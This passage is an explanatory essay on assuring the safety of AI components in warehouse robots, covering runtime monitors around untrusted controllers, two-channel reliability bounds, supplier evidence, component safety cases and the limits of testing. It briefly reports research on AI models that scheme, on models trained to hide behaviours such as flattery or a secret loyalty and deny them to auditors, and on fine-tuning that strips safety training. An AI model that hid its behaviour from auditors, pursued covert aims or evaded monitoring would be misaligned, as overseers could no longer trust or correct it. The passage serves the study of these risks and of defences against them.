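and the untrusted controller resumes when $s \in \phi_{\text{safer}}$. Here $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of safe states, $\phi_{\text{safer}}$ is the smaller set inside it, and the asterisk means "under any controller". The module looks two intervals ahead because it won't check again for one interval, and the fallback controller then needs time to act.

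For the warehouse robot, a state would count as safe only if the gap to the nearest person was at least the distance in the table. Suppose the module checks every 0.1 seconds, on top of the 0.3-second reaction time. At top speed, the gap can shrink by 3.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 metres in two intervals, so the fallback has to take over at 3.52 metres. The integrator might return control only at 4 metres, so the robot doesn't keep switching back and forth. A slower module would need a wider margin, and the fallback would control the robot more of the time.

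Desai and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe set if a few conditions hold. From any safe state, the fallback controller must be able to keep the robot safe indefinitely. The smaller set must contain only states from which no commands can make the robot unsafe within two intervals. Both controllers must also run at least as often as the decision module. Beyond this, the proof requires only that the untrusted controller's commands belong to a known set, so an integrator could use a bought vision-language-action model as the untrusted controller without seeing its weights.

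They tried the framework on a surveillance drone. The untrusted controller, taken from a widely used autopilot, flew fast but sometimes overshot its route and hit obstacles. A flight between the test points took 10 seconds with this controller alone, 24 with the fallback alone and 14 with the two combined. A second module kept the drone from running out of power. It made the drone land when the worst possible battery drain over the next two intervals would leave too little charge to land, and did not release it until the battery was more than 85 per cent full. A third module rejected routes that ran through obstacles. To produce such routes, the researchers planted bugs in a third-party route planner.

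In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres, the fallback controllers prevented 109 potential failures, and the untrusted controllers flew the drone more than 96 per cent of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each crash, the decision module switched correctly, but the computer did not run the fallback controller in time. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. The proof assumes that the programs run on schedule, so the crashes do not contradict it, but an integrator has to verify the computer and its operating system as well as the switching rule.

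The test was also easier than a warehouse. The obstacles did not move, the drone had a map of them, there was no wind, and the researchers trusted the software that estimated the drone's position. A warehouse guard has to detect moving people who aren't on any map. The framework also has no way for one module's switch to trigger another's. This matters for an arm on a mobile base, because braking the base hard may be unsafe while the arm is still swinging a heavy carton.

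### When nobody can verify the fallback

A wheeled base can usually just stop, and engineers can verify a stop. An aircraft in flight has no such option. Its fallback controller has to steer, sometimes around other aircraft, and may be nearly as hard to verify as the controller it replaces. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that the fallback can be a black box too, if the system checks each of its plans before relying on it. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines that software controls.)

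At every step, the untrusted controller proposes one command, and the fallback controller adds commands that should then bring the machine to safety. The decision module simulates the whole plan and accepts it only if the machine would stay safe throughout and could then repeat the last command forever without danger. For a wheeled robot, the last command could be "stay still". If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or if the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

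The machine starts with a stored plan that is safe forever, and the decision module replaces that plan only with another that is safe forever, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. Both controllers can therefore be wrong, or even freeze, without endangering the machine. The safety proof by Mehmood and colleagues still assumes a correct decision module and a safe first plan. The module's predictions also require an accurate model of how the machine moves and of everything that might disturb it.

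In one simulation of the design, twelve robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side, using controllers that did not guarantee collision avoidance. The decision module rejected ten plans, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, against a required minimum of 1.7. In another simulation, neural networks served as the fallback for F-16 aircraft on crossing paths. When three aircraft used the networks directly, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen, against a required minimum of 1,500.

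Margins that thin are efficient because the module intervened no more than it had to, but they leave no room for a mistake in the model. In the aircraft tests, the module only had to predict simulated aircraft, which is much easier than predicting real ones. Mehmood and colleagues did show that the module can allow for uncertainty. For seven robots with noisy position readings or small random disturbances, it calculated the range of possible future positions in about two milliseconds on a laptop. A packer's movements are harder to bound than sensor noise, and the integrator would again have to assume a top speed for her.

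### A monitor that might be perfect

Neither proof gives the integrator a rate of dangerous failure to compare with an integrity level. Suppose that the arm's software does something dangerous on one in a thousand of the occasions when safety depends on it, and that the monitor fails equally often. Both can be expected to fail together more than once in a million occasions, the figure found by multiplying the two rates, because experiments with independently written programs have shown that some situations are hard for all of them. For example, a dark corner that causes one program to fail is likely to make the other fail too.

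Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. They began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might plausibly have no design faults at all. For a system like this, they ask how likely it is that the simple channel is imperfect, instead of how often it fails. If $p_A$ is the probability that the complex channel fails on a given occasion and $p_B$ is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, then

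$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

With one in a thousand for each, the chance of system failure is at most one in a million.

The proof starts from the fact that the system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel never fails, so a system failure requires the complex channel to fail and the simple one to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. If both probabilities are known, learning that the simple channel is imperfect therefore doesn't change the probability that the complex channel will fail on a given occasion, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, a follow-up by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise restricts this multiplication to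 special cases in which one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

In practice nobody knows either probability exactly, and a misunderstanding of the safety requirements could cause both channels to fail. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a term for common causes, and suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value. This raises the total from 1 in a million to 11 in a million, almost all of it from common causes.

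For a monitor that watches a continuously working machine, as in the warehouse, the corresponding formula is

$$\text{dangerous failure rate} \le M + F_A \times P_B$$

where $F_A$ is the rate at which the untrusted component violates the safety requirement, $P_B$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and $M$ is the rate of dangerous failures due to anything the two share, such as a sensor. Suppose that the arm's software would endanger someone once in a thousand hours and that the monitor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect. If they share nothing, the bound is one dangerous failure in a million hours, the lax end of SIL 2. If they share a camera that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the bound is eleven times higher and the robot misses SIL 2.

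These figures are also in tension with the pure dependability perspective, since the product is small partly because the untrusted component is fairly reliable. If the arm's software did something dangerous every hour, the same monitor would give a bound of only one failure in a thousand hours. An integrator who gives the AI no credit for reliability must rely entirely on the monitor, and one who gives it some credit needs the kind of behavioural evidence that Shen recommends.

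The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed, so two fleets with the same average failure rate can carry very different risks. For the fleet of a thousand robots that together work five million hours a year, the formula allows an average of five dangerous failures a year. But all the robots have the same monitor, so it is either perfect in every robot or imperfect in every robot. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the fleet has no such failures and a 0.1 per cent chance that it could have up to 5,000 a year, although its owner would presumably stop the robots long before then. The owner should therefore investigate even a single failure of the monitor as a possible fault in every robot.

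Perfection here applies only to the monitor's design, not to hardware that wears out, and it means only that the monitor never misses the condition it was built to check. That condition may still be a poor sign of danger. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in 1997 on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible and therefore as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working as designed, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. In the warehouse, a monitor could check perfectly whether the scanner registers an object within 2.88 metres, but not whether a person is in danger, so nobody could plausibly claim perfection for the bought detector.

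### Should AI have any part in a safety function?

The strictest version of this position would keep AI out of safety functions altogether. Michael Bearman defends it in *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026). He would let AI choose routes and learn from repeated trips, but wants a separate system with defined, verifiable logic to decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker. A chatbot's invented citation may be an inconvenience, but a comparable mistake in a warehouse could involve a 3,000-pound vehicle. Bearman also argues that a high performance level requires the safety system to work whether or not the AI has interpreted the scene correctly.

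Bearman is chief legal and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, according to *Michael Bearman*, his contributor page at EHS Today. The company sells autonomous mobile robots, so he has a commercial interest in his article's favourable comparison of them with humanoids, a possible competitor. His point about humanoids is still sound. A wheeled robot that loses power stays where it is, but a two-legged one weighing up to 150 pounds falls over, perhaps onto someone, so cutting the power is not a safe fallback for every robot.

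A separate safety layer can also miss hazards, as an accident described in the article shows. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. According to Bearman, the robot did what its designers intended, but the safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. Bearman concludes that every site needs its own risk assessment before a robot arrives. Keeping AI out of the safety system would not have prevented the accident, because nobody had identified the hazard.

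The main objection to the strict view is that conventional sensors cannot tell enough things apart, so they stop the robot too often in places not arranged for it. The scanner registers a person's legs and an abandoned trolley in much the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer conventional guards but acknowledge that these may intervene too often and too crudely, with late detections and false alarms that lead to emergency braking. Such guards can also fail to prevent some kinds of accident. In American Automobile Association tests that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at junctions.

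The warehouse shows how much a safety layer could disrupt work. Suppose that the base is standing still, the arm can reach a metre beyond it, and the arm takes 1.1 seconds to stop. A packer could walk 1.76 metres in that time, so the scanner would have to stop the arm whenever it detected legs within 2.76 metres of the base. In an aisle three metres wide, anyone walking past would stop the arm. The scanner would still miss a packer in the next aisle who reached through the shelf above its scanning plane, so the integrator would have to put a solid back on the shelf or buy more sensors. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* treats a robot that cannot move as a hazard in itself. A robot that stopped in front of a fire exit, for example, could block people's escape.

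Experiments confirm that safeguards reduce productivity, but not that the loss is always unacceptable. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project for Hitachi in which the German research institute put safeguards around a robot arm's learned motion planner. In 10,000 simulated scenarios with a human worker, each safeguard made the arm safer, and the full set worked best. The safeguards sometimes intervened when the arm would have finished safely without them. Fraunhofer IKS judged the lost productivity acceptable, but published no figures that would let an integrator check whether it would also be acceptable in a busier workplace. In the SOTER experiments, the drone's trips took 40 per cent longer with the safety module, a delay that a warehouse owner might well refuse to accept.

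Bloomfield and Rushby propose a compromise modelled on nuclear power stations, where a limitation system corrects most problems before the emergency shutdown has to act. In a robot, a second AI system with a cautious view of its surroundings would serve as the limitation system, with a conventional guard as the last resort. They also suggest using several conventional guards, each suited to particular conditions, with a reliable way of selecting the right one. The whole robot has to be designed around this arrangement. A purchased arm-control model trained without the guard may keep producing fast, harmless movements that trigger an emergency stop, and the integrator may need the supplier's help to retrain it.

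In the warehouse, the person detector could take the middle position. When it reported a packer turning into the aisle, the robot would finish its movement and fold its arm over the base. The scanner's stopping zone could then shrink from 2.76 to 1.76 metres, provided a verified sensor confirmed the arm was folded. If the detector missed her, the arm would still be extended, the larger zone would still apply, and the scanner would stop the arm. The detector's mistakes would delay the robot's work, and the integrator would need much weaker evidence about the detector than if it alone protected the packer from the arm.

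## The case for requiring evidence from inside the supplier's development

The supplier of the warehouse person detector can count how many of its training images show people in reflective vests. Without access to those images, the integrator has to dress colleagues in vests and stage encounters until it finds a weakness or runs out of budget. People who want to require evidence from inside the supplier's development think integrators shouldn't have to find out by experiment what the supplier could look up.

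### What queries leave out

Casper and colleagues make this case most fully. They wrote about outside auditors, mainly of language models, but their criticisms of testing by queries alone also apply to a detector. A system has so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures they don't think to test for. The detector might miss anyone whose pale shirt lines up with a white carton, and a tester working through a list of postures and garments would find that combination only by luck. Casper and colleagues add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. One such assumption, in Shen's trust contract, is that the tests represent the conditions of use. That is enough to estimate how often common failures happen, but it helps much less with rare ones.

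The choice of queries can also mislead. A supplier who knows that the acceptance test features kneeling packers in blue overalls can train the detector on blue overalls. The score then improves even though the detector still misses kneeling packers in grey.

Queries also cannot show whether a behavior comes from the model or from the ordinary code around it. Suppose the detector's software discards any detection that lasts fewer than three frames, to prevent false stops. It would be slow to report a hand that suddenly appears from behind a shelf. Tests would reveal the delay but not whether the network or the filter caused it. The supplier could fix the filter by changing a setting, whereas the network might need retraining.

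### What the supplier's evidence adds

An assessor who has the model's weights can use gradients to search for failures. The search calculates which pixel changes would most reduce the detector's confidence that a person is present, makes them, and repeats. According to Casper and colleagues, this finds weaknesses in vision systems much more effectively than an unguided search. Many attacks on closed models start with gradients from an open model, in the hope that the closed one shares its weaknesses. However, nobody in the warehouse is tampering with pixels, and a speckle pattern that hides a packer may never occur by accident. The integrator would learn more from a search limited to changes that do occur, such as glare, blur and a badly placed carton.

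Activations can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which test results alone rarely do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If a classifier that reads the chatbot's activations cannot tell conservative users from liberal ones, the chatbot is unlikely to treat them differently. An assessor could check the same way whether the detector's activations reveal that a packer is wearing a vest. They probably would, but that would show only that the network has the information, not that the vest affects detection.

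Fine-tuning can bring back abilities a developer tried to train away. This matters little for a detector but could matter for the arm. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An integrator who fine-tunes a vision-language-action model on its own cartons should therefore check whether any restraint the supplier trained into the model remains.

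With access to the training data, an assessor can trace a failure to its source or notice a gap in the data before it causes a failure. Internal test results show which conditions the supplier has already tested. If the supplier has tested 5,000 encounters in bright light and 40 in dim light, the integrator should spend most of its own 600 encounters in the dim loading bay. A description of the training method can reveal shortcuts, such as hiring only young, able-bodied people to pose for the images.

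These records are probably more useful to most integrators than the weights, because an ordinary safety engineer can use them. But they can't replace tests, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models, as Cen and Alur pointed out.

### Showing evidence without giving it away

Suppliers worry that an assessor will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk:

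- The supplier can keep the model on its own computers and let assessors run their analyses through an interface that doesn't release the weights.
- Assessors can develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, which they may inspect freely, and then submit the tests for the supplier to run on the real ones.
- Assessors can work at the supplier's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so inspectors do at nuclear sites.
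- Contracts can bind assessors to confidentiality, and the law can forbid conflicts of interest, as happens in financial auditing.

The interface is the hardest of these to design well. Sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm, but some apparently harmless calculations could let an assessor reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues also point out that a supplier's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to recruit those employees.

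Simpler evidence would be enough for the warehouse integrator's question about vests. The supplier could count the relevant images by posture and lighting and send a table of the counts, which an independent assessor could check. Whether anyone can make the supplier do this depends on contracts and the law.

### Components built for an unknown product

Makers of conventional safety components know how their products can fail, but often don't know what machine they will end up in. Only the integrator knows the safety function, the site and the maintenance arrangements. *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), published by the 61508 Association, an industry group, explains that anyone who claims a component complies with IEC 61508 must therefore supply a safety manual with the information an integrator needs to use it safely. A certificate is optional, and anyone can issue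 one. The Association warns that a component with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply.

Much of a typical manual concerns hardware, such as how often each part fails. For software, the maker describes the interfaces, the computer the software needs, the safe state it enters when something goes wrong, and the assumptions its developers made. The maker must also justify its claims. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* requirements, for devices that exchange safety messages over a network, include a way to calculate the response time. A similar calculation from the detector's supplier would help the warehouse integrator check any reaction time it assumes when setting a stopping distance.

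In the car industry, a component developed without knowledge of the final vehicle is a "safety element out of context". Under ISO 26262, the supplier documents its assumptions about what the vehicle will require, and the car maker checks that they hold. ISO 26262 mainly covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers functions that work as designed but not well enough, as when a detector misses kneeling people. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes how the supplier then also documents the component's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. This combined documentation is the closest existing model for a learned component.

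Railways separate the product from its use most strictly. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026*, the British edition of the European signalling standard, is meant to help railways accept one another's approvals of generic products, but not of specific installations. CRR, the Irish railway regulator, lets a supplier's generic safety case support an application but requires a project-specific safety case before it accepts a system.

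| Arrangement | What the supplier hands over | What the integrator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 safety manual | Functions and time limits, hardware failure modes and rates, software assumptions, safe state, permitted configurations, restrictions on use | Meet the restrictions and show that the complete safety function reaches its integrity level |
| ISO 26262 safety element out of context | Assumed safety requirements, assumptions about the vehicle, evidence that the component meets the requirements | Confirm the assumptions in the real vehicle, or change the vehicle or the component |
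| The ISO 21448 equivalent | Assumptions of use, known weaknesses, conditions that trigger them | Establish that the assumptions hold for the whole vehicle |
| Railway generic product safety case | A safety case for the product, with safety application conditions that users must fulfil | Fulfil the conditions and write a safety case for the installation |

None of these arrangements requires the supplier to show its source code to the integrator. The 61508 Association recommends a separate independent assessment of each component, in which the assessor sees the confidential design information. The integrator receives the conclusions and the conditions attached to them.

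### A robot maker without a component safety case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to apply this practice to a frontier AI model. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the engineers and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent (an AI system that writes and changes software) that uses Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to produce code for the robots. The researchers chose this model because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own).

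RobotCorp wanted to use this as a component safety case, a safety case for one component that an integrator can include in its own safety case, but it was little help. It covered only Google's internal use and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The researchers defined "severe harm" as losses of more than a billion dollars, whereas RobotCorp's limit was ten million dollars. Both the researchers and outside reviewers had also raised objections that nobody had resolved. Instead of deciding whether to deploy the agent, the team eventually decided only whether to keep investing in controls and evidence.

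Barrett and colleagues report that frontier AI developers do not currently provide component safety cases for their customers. They recommend that a developer should supply:

- the assumptions under which its safety claim holds, and the resulting obligations on the integrator
- the ways the model can fail or come under attack, with a reliability analysis, so that integrators don't have to reverse-engineer the hazards
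- results of capability tests, tied to an identified version and set-up, that help integrators judge how capable an adversary the model could be

This was a role-play with one model and one published case, and the researchers did not survey suppliers of robot components. A person detector also has only one task and one kind of output, so its supplier should be able to describe how it fails far more completely than the developer of a general-purpose coding agent could.

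Bloomfield also co-wrote the argument for confining AI with guards, and the RobotCorp paper recommends this approach to AI developers. Demanding evidence and confining a component are therefore compatible. An engineer designing a guard needs to know how the component fails, and a supplier's list of failure modes is a good starting point.

### Assumptions of use for the warehouse detector

A component safety case for the warehouse detector would have to include assumptions of use, the conditions that the integrator must ensure for the supplier's safety claims to hold. They might look like this, with invented figures:

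| Assumption of use | What the integrator can do | Can it check alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The camera is 1.8 to 2.2 metres above the floor and tilts by no more than 10 degrees | Measure it | Yes |
| Light in the aisle stays between 50 and 1,000 lux | Record light levels on every shift | Yes |
| No other program runs on the detector's computer | Inspect the computer | Yes |
| At least half of each person's body is in view | Map the blind spots behind shelves and cartons | Partly, because the stock moves |
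| Nobody lies or crawls in the aisle while the arm has power | Train the staff | Partly, because a packer may collapse |
| The installed version is the one the supplier tested | Compare the file with a digital fingerprint from the supplier | No, and the comparison is impossible if the supplier hosts the model |
| Workwear resembles the workwear in the training images | List what the packers wear | No |
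| Any backup detector learned from different images | Ask both suppliers | No |

The integrator can check the first three assumptions alone. Nobody can guarantee the next two, so the integrator needs other protection for when they fail. The laser scanner would detect a packer who had collapsed, but not a hand hidden behind a carton.

Integrators need information that only suppliers have about model updates, training images and the overlap between different detectors' training data. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that third parties may update a model outside the system owner's control, which undermines a safety case written for a fixed version. An integrator can test a detector on every garment in its own lockers, but it can't tell which garments most need testing without knowing how many training images showed each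 one. Two detectors from different suppliers may have learned from the same public images and so miss the same people, which would make one a poor backup for the other.

A simple range also hides differences within it. The detector may work much better at 900 lux than at 60. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a contract for each component, with a safety guarantee that depends on the situation and a record of how strongly the evidence supports that guarantee. The detector's guarantee for a dim aisle can then serve as evidence for the assumptions of the next component, such as the program that folds the arm when someone approaches.

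The integrator still has to connect the supplier's figures to the safety of the robot. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that safety cases for perception components in automated driving lacked this connection, and proposed a template for it. Suppose the arm in the warehouse has to stop for a packer ten times an hour, and the supplier guarantees that the detector will miss no more than 1 per cent of encounters. If the arm relied on the detector alone, it could fail to stop once every ten hours, 100,000 times as often as SIL 2 allows. The guarantee would be good enough only if something else also protected the packer.

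### What a model card leaves out

Many AI developers already publish model cards, which are short structured descriptions of a trained model. *Enhancing Software Product Lines with Machine Learning Components* (Cobaleda, Carvajal and colleagues, 2025) adapts the format for engineers who choose and integrate third-party components but are not data scientists. Its card has fields for the version, intended and out-of-scope uses, performance figures, hardware requirements and caveats.

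On such a card for the warehouse detector, the supplier might state that the model is for indoor use, detects 97 per cent of the people in a test set, needs a certain graphics processor and may perform worse in poor light. This would help an integrator draw up a shortlist, but "poor light" is too vague for an electrician to measure, unlike a minimum of 50 lux. The supplier also doesn't have to include how the detector fails, how long it takes to respond or what the integrator must do to keep people safe. A card with all this added would be close to a safety manual.

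An integrator who reads only a summary accuracy figure can miss a component's worst case. Cobaleda and colleagues propose accompanying the card with a profile of how a component's accuracy varies with context. In their example, a fraud detector for an online shop has a stated accuracy range of 88 to 95 per cent, but the same profile gives 75 per cent for international transactions at weekends.

### The cost of disclosure and the limits of understanding

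Suppliers have reasons to resist providing this evidence even when their secrets are safe. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that an audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a supplier's reputation and perhaps make it legally liable. Writing a safety manual also takes skilled work, and a supplier that releases a new model every few months would have to keep revising it. A small customer, such as a warehouse firm that buys two robots, has little power to make a supplier provide the evidence.

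The extra work for suppliers has to be weighed against the work it saves integrators. If a supplier sells a detector to 500 integrators, one good set of tests in dim light could spare most of them from running their own. Suppliers could also limit the work that revisions create by keeping one version unchanged for several years for customers who use it near people.

A more fundamental objection is that full access may not lead to understanding, and recent experiments give this some support. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting to them. They then had an AI agent investigate each model with various tools. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used another model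 to write many varied openings for the target model to continue and needed no access to the weights. Tools that read or altered the activations helped with some models, but none did as well as the best query-based tool.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found little benefit from giving the auditor a model's weights. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. It also described two unaltered neural networks about equally well with and without their weights, scoring 0.951 and 0.947 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But these models had only 25 inputs, whereas a camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. The planted flaws were also large, and the instructions named the three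 kinds of problem to look for. The auditor raised many false or trivial alarms too: of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60 per cent failed their test.

Both experiments used planted flaws, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether results with planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Neither experiment involved a vision system, where gradients are more useful than they are with text. Still, the results suggest that an integrator with a limited budget should not ask for access to the weights first. They are not evidence against asking for training data, failure records or assumptions of use, because neither experiment tested what an auditor could do with those. An auditor can, for example, count the vests in a network's training images without understanding the network.

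Barrett and colleagues add that it may be useful to know when people cannot understand an advanced AI system. If the detector's supplier has every file and still cannot explain why the detector misses some kneeling packers, the integrator should use the detector for a task in which a miss only delays the robot.

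## How low a failure rate testing and field use can demonstrate

The person detector in the warehouse missed three of 600 staged encounters. Suppose the supplier delivers a better version, which then runs for 1,000 hours without missing anyone. The integrator can be fairly sure that it doesn't fail every day, but the run is very weak evidence that it meets the target of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A failure-free test has to last about three times as long as the average time between failures that the tester wants to demonstrate.

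### The value of a run without failures

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the chance that a program will keep working after a period without failures. They assumed that failures occur at random, at a constant average rate $\lambda$, so the program runs for $t_0$ hours without failing with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$.

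Nobody knows $\lambda$, so they used Bayes' theorem, a rule for combining what an observer believed beforehand (the prior) with what the observer has since seen. To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they treated every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t_0$ failure-free hours, a rate is plausible to the extent that it would have made such a run likely:

$$p(\lambda \mid \text{no failures in } t_0) = t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}$$

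The factor $t_0$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the next $t$ hours, we average the chance of surviving them over all possible rates:

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, so a detector that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. Its chance of working for another million hours is 1,000 in 1,001,000, or about 0.1 per cent.

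Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. It treats a thousand failures an hour as no less plausible than one failure a century, and most engineers know more than that about what they have built. So they also considered an observer who already has confidence in the software and wants to be 50 per cent sure, after a test of only 1,000 hours, that it will last a million hours. In their example, the observer must already be 45.8 per cent sure of this before the test. The test adds only 4.2 percentage points, so nearly all the final confidence comes from the observer's prior belief.

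Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a tester would wait to see a single failure. They considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running non-stop, the first failure would take about 114 years on average to appear.

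Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help much, because the faults that cause frequent failures come to light first and each remaining fault takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose average time between failures rose about 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to another program's failures and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

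### How many hours the warehouse robot needs

The warehouse target is 10,000 times less strict than the aircraft one. To calculate how much testing it requires, the integrator can again presume that the component falls short, and look for a run so long that a stopping function exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it. A run of $T$ hours without failure has probability $e^{-\lambda T}$, so

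$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For a failure rate of one in a million hours, $T$ is 3 million hours. Running round the clock, one robot would need 342 years to accumulate that time, and 1,000 robots would need 125 days. The Bayesian calculation with no prior knowledge gives the same $T$.

One failure during the test doesn't end it, provided the supplier leaves the software alone. The integrator now needs the chance of seeing at most one failure to be 5 per cent:

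$$e^{-\lambda T}(1 + \lambda T) = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \approx \frac{4.74}{\lambda}$$

If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days for the same fleet. The integrator should decide beforehand which of the two tests to run. An integrator who plans to stop at 3 million hours if there are no failures, and to continue to 4.7 million if there is one, has a 7.6 per cent chance, instead of 5 per cent, of accepting a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. If the supplier repairs the fault, the robot has new software and the count may have to start again.

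| Target: at most one dangerous failure in | Hours with no failures | Hours with one failure | Time for 1,000 robots, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 470,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 million hours (lax end of SIL 2) | 3 million | 4.7 million | 125 days |
| 10 million hours (strict end of SIL 2) | 30 million | 47 million | 3.4 years |
| 100 million hours (strict end of SIL 3) | 300 million | 474 million | 34 years |

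These hours count only if they include the situations the component must handle. For example, time in an empty aisle does not test a person detector. If the arm has to stop for a packer ten times an hour, 3 million hours include 30 million encounters. By the same rule of three, 600 staged encounters without a miss would show only that the detector misses fewer than one in 200, which at ten encounters an hour could mean a miss as often as every 20 hours.

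Even a successful test leaves considerable doubt about a large fleet. The thousand robots in the earlier example together work 5 million hours a year. If the observer had no prior knowledge and saw 3 million test hours without failure, the chance that the fleet gets through its first year without a dangerous failure is 3 / (3 + 5), or 37.5 per cent.

The calculation is also circular for a new product, because it requires a thousand robots at work before the first is approved. A firm with two robots would need 171 years to gather the hours. A supplier with many customers could gather them much faster, but people would need other protection in the meantime, such as a closed aisle or the laser scanner.

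### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have faced this problem on a larger scale than any other machine that works among people. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated how far they would have to drive to show that they were no worse than human drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. By the rule of three, a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover the full distance.

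Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent would take far more driving. A company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement over human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before releasing their cars.

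Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic is right, but their best-known figures depend on pessimistic choices. A company that improves on human drivers by much more than 20 per cent needs fewer miles to show it, and a fleet can be much larger than 100 vehicles. Deaths are also the rarest outcome, and the failure-free distance they give for reported injuries is only 3.9 million miles. A car that is far better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. They also assumed a constant failure rate, whereas developers keep changing the software.

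Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The second figure implies that Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 85 and 99 per cent, but chance cannot explain the difference between 3 and 58.

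The estimate for injuries has also held up as the mileage grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a comparison after the first 7.1 million miles had already found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. A fairly short record therefore gave much the same estimate as a much longer one, at least for outcomes that occur often enough to count.

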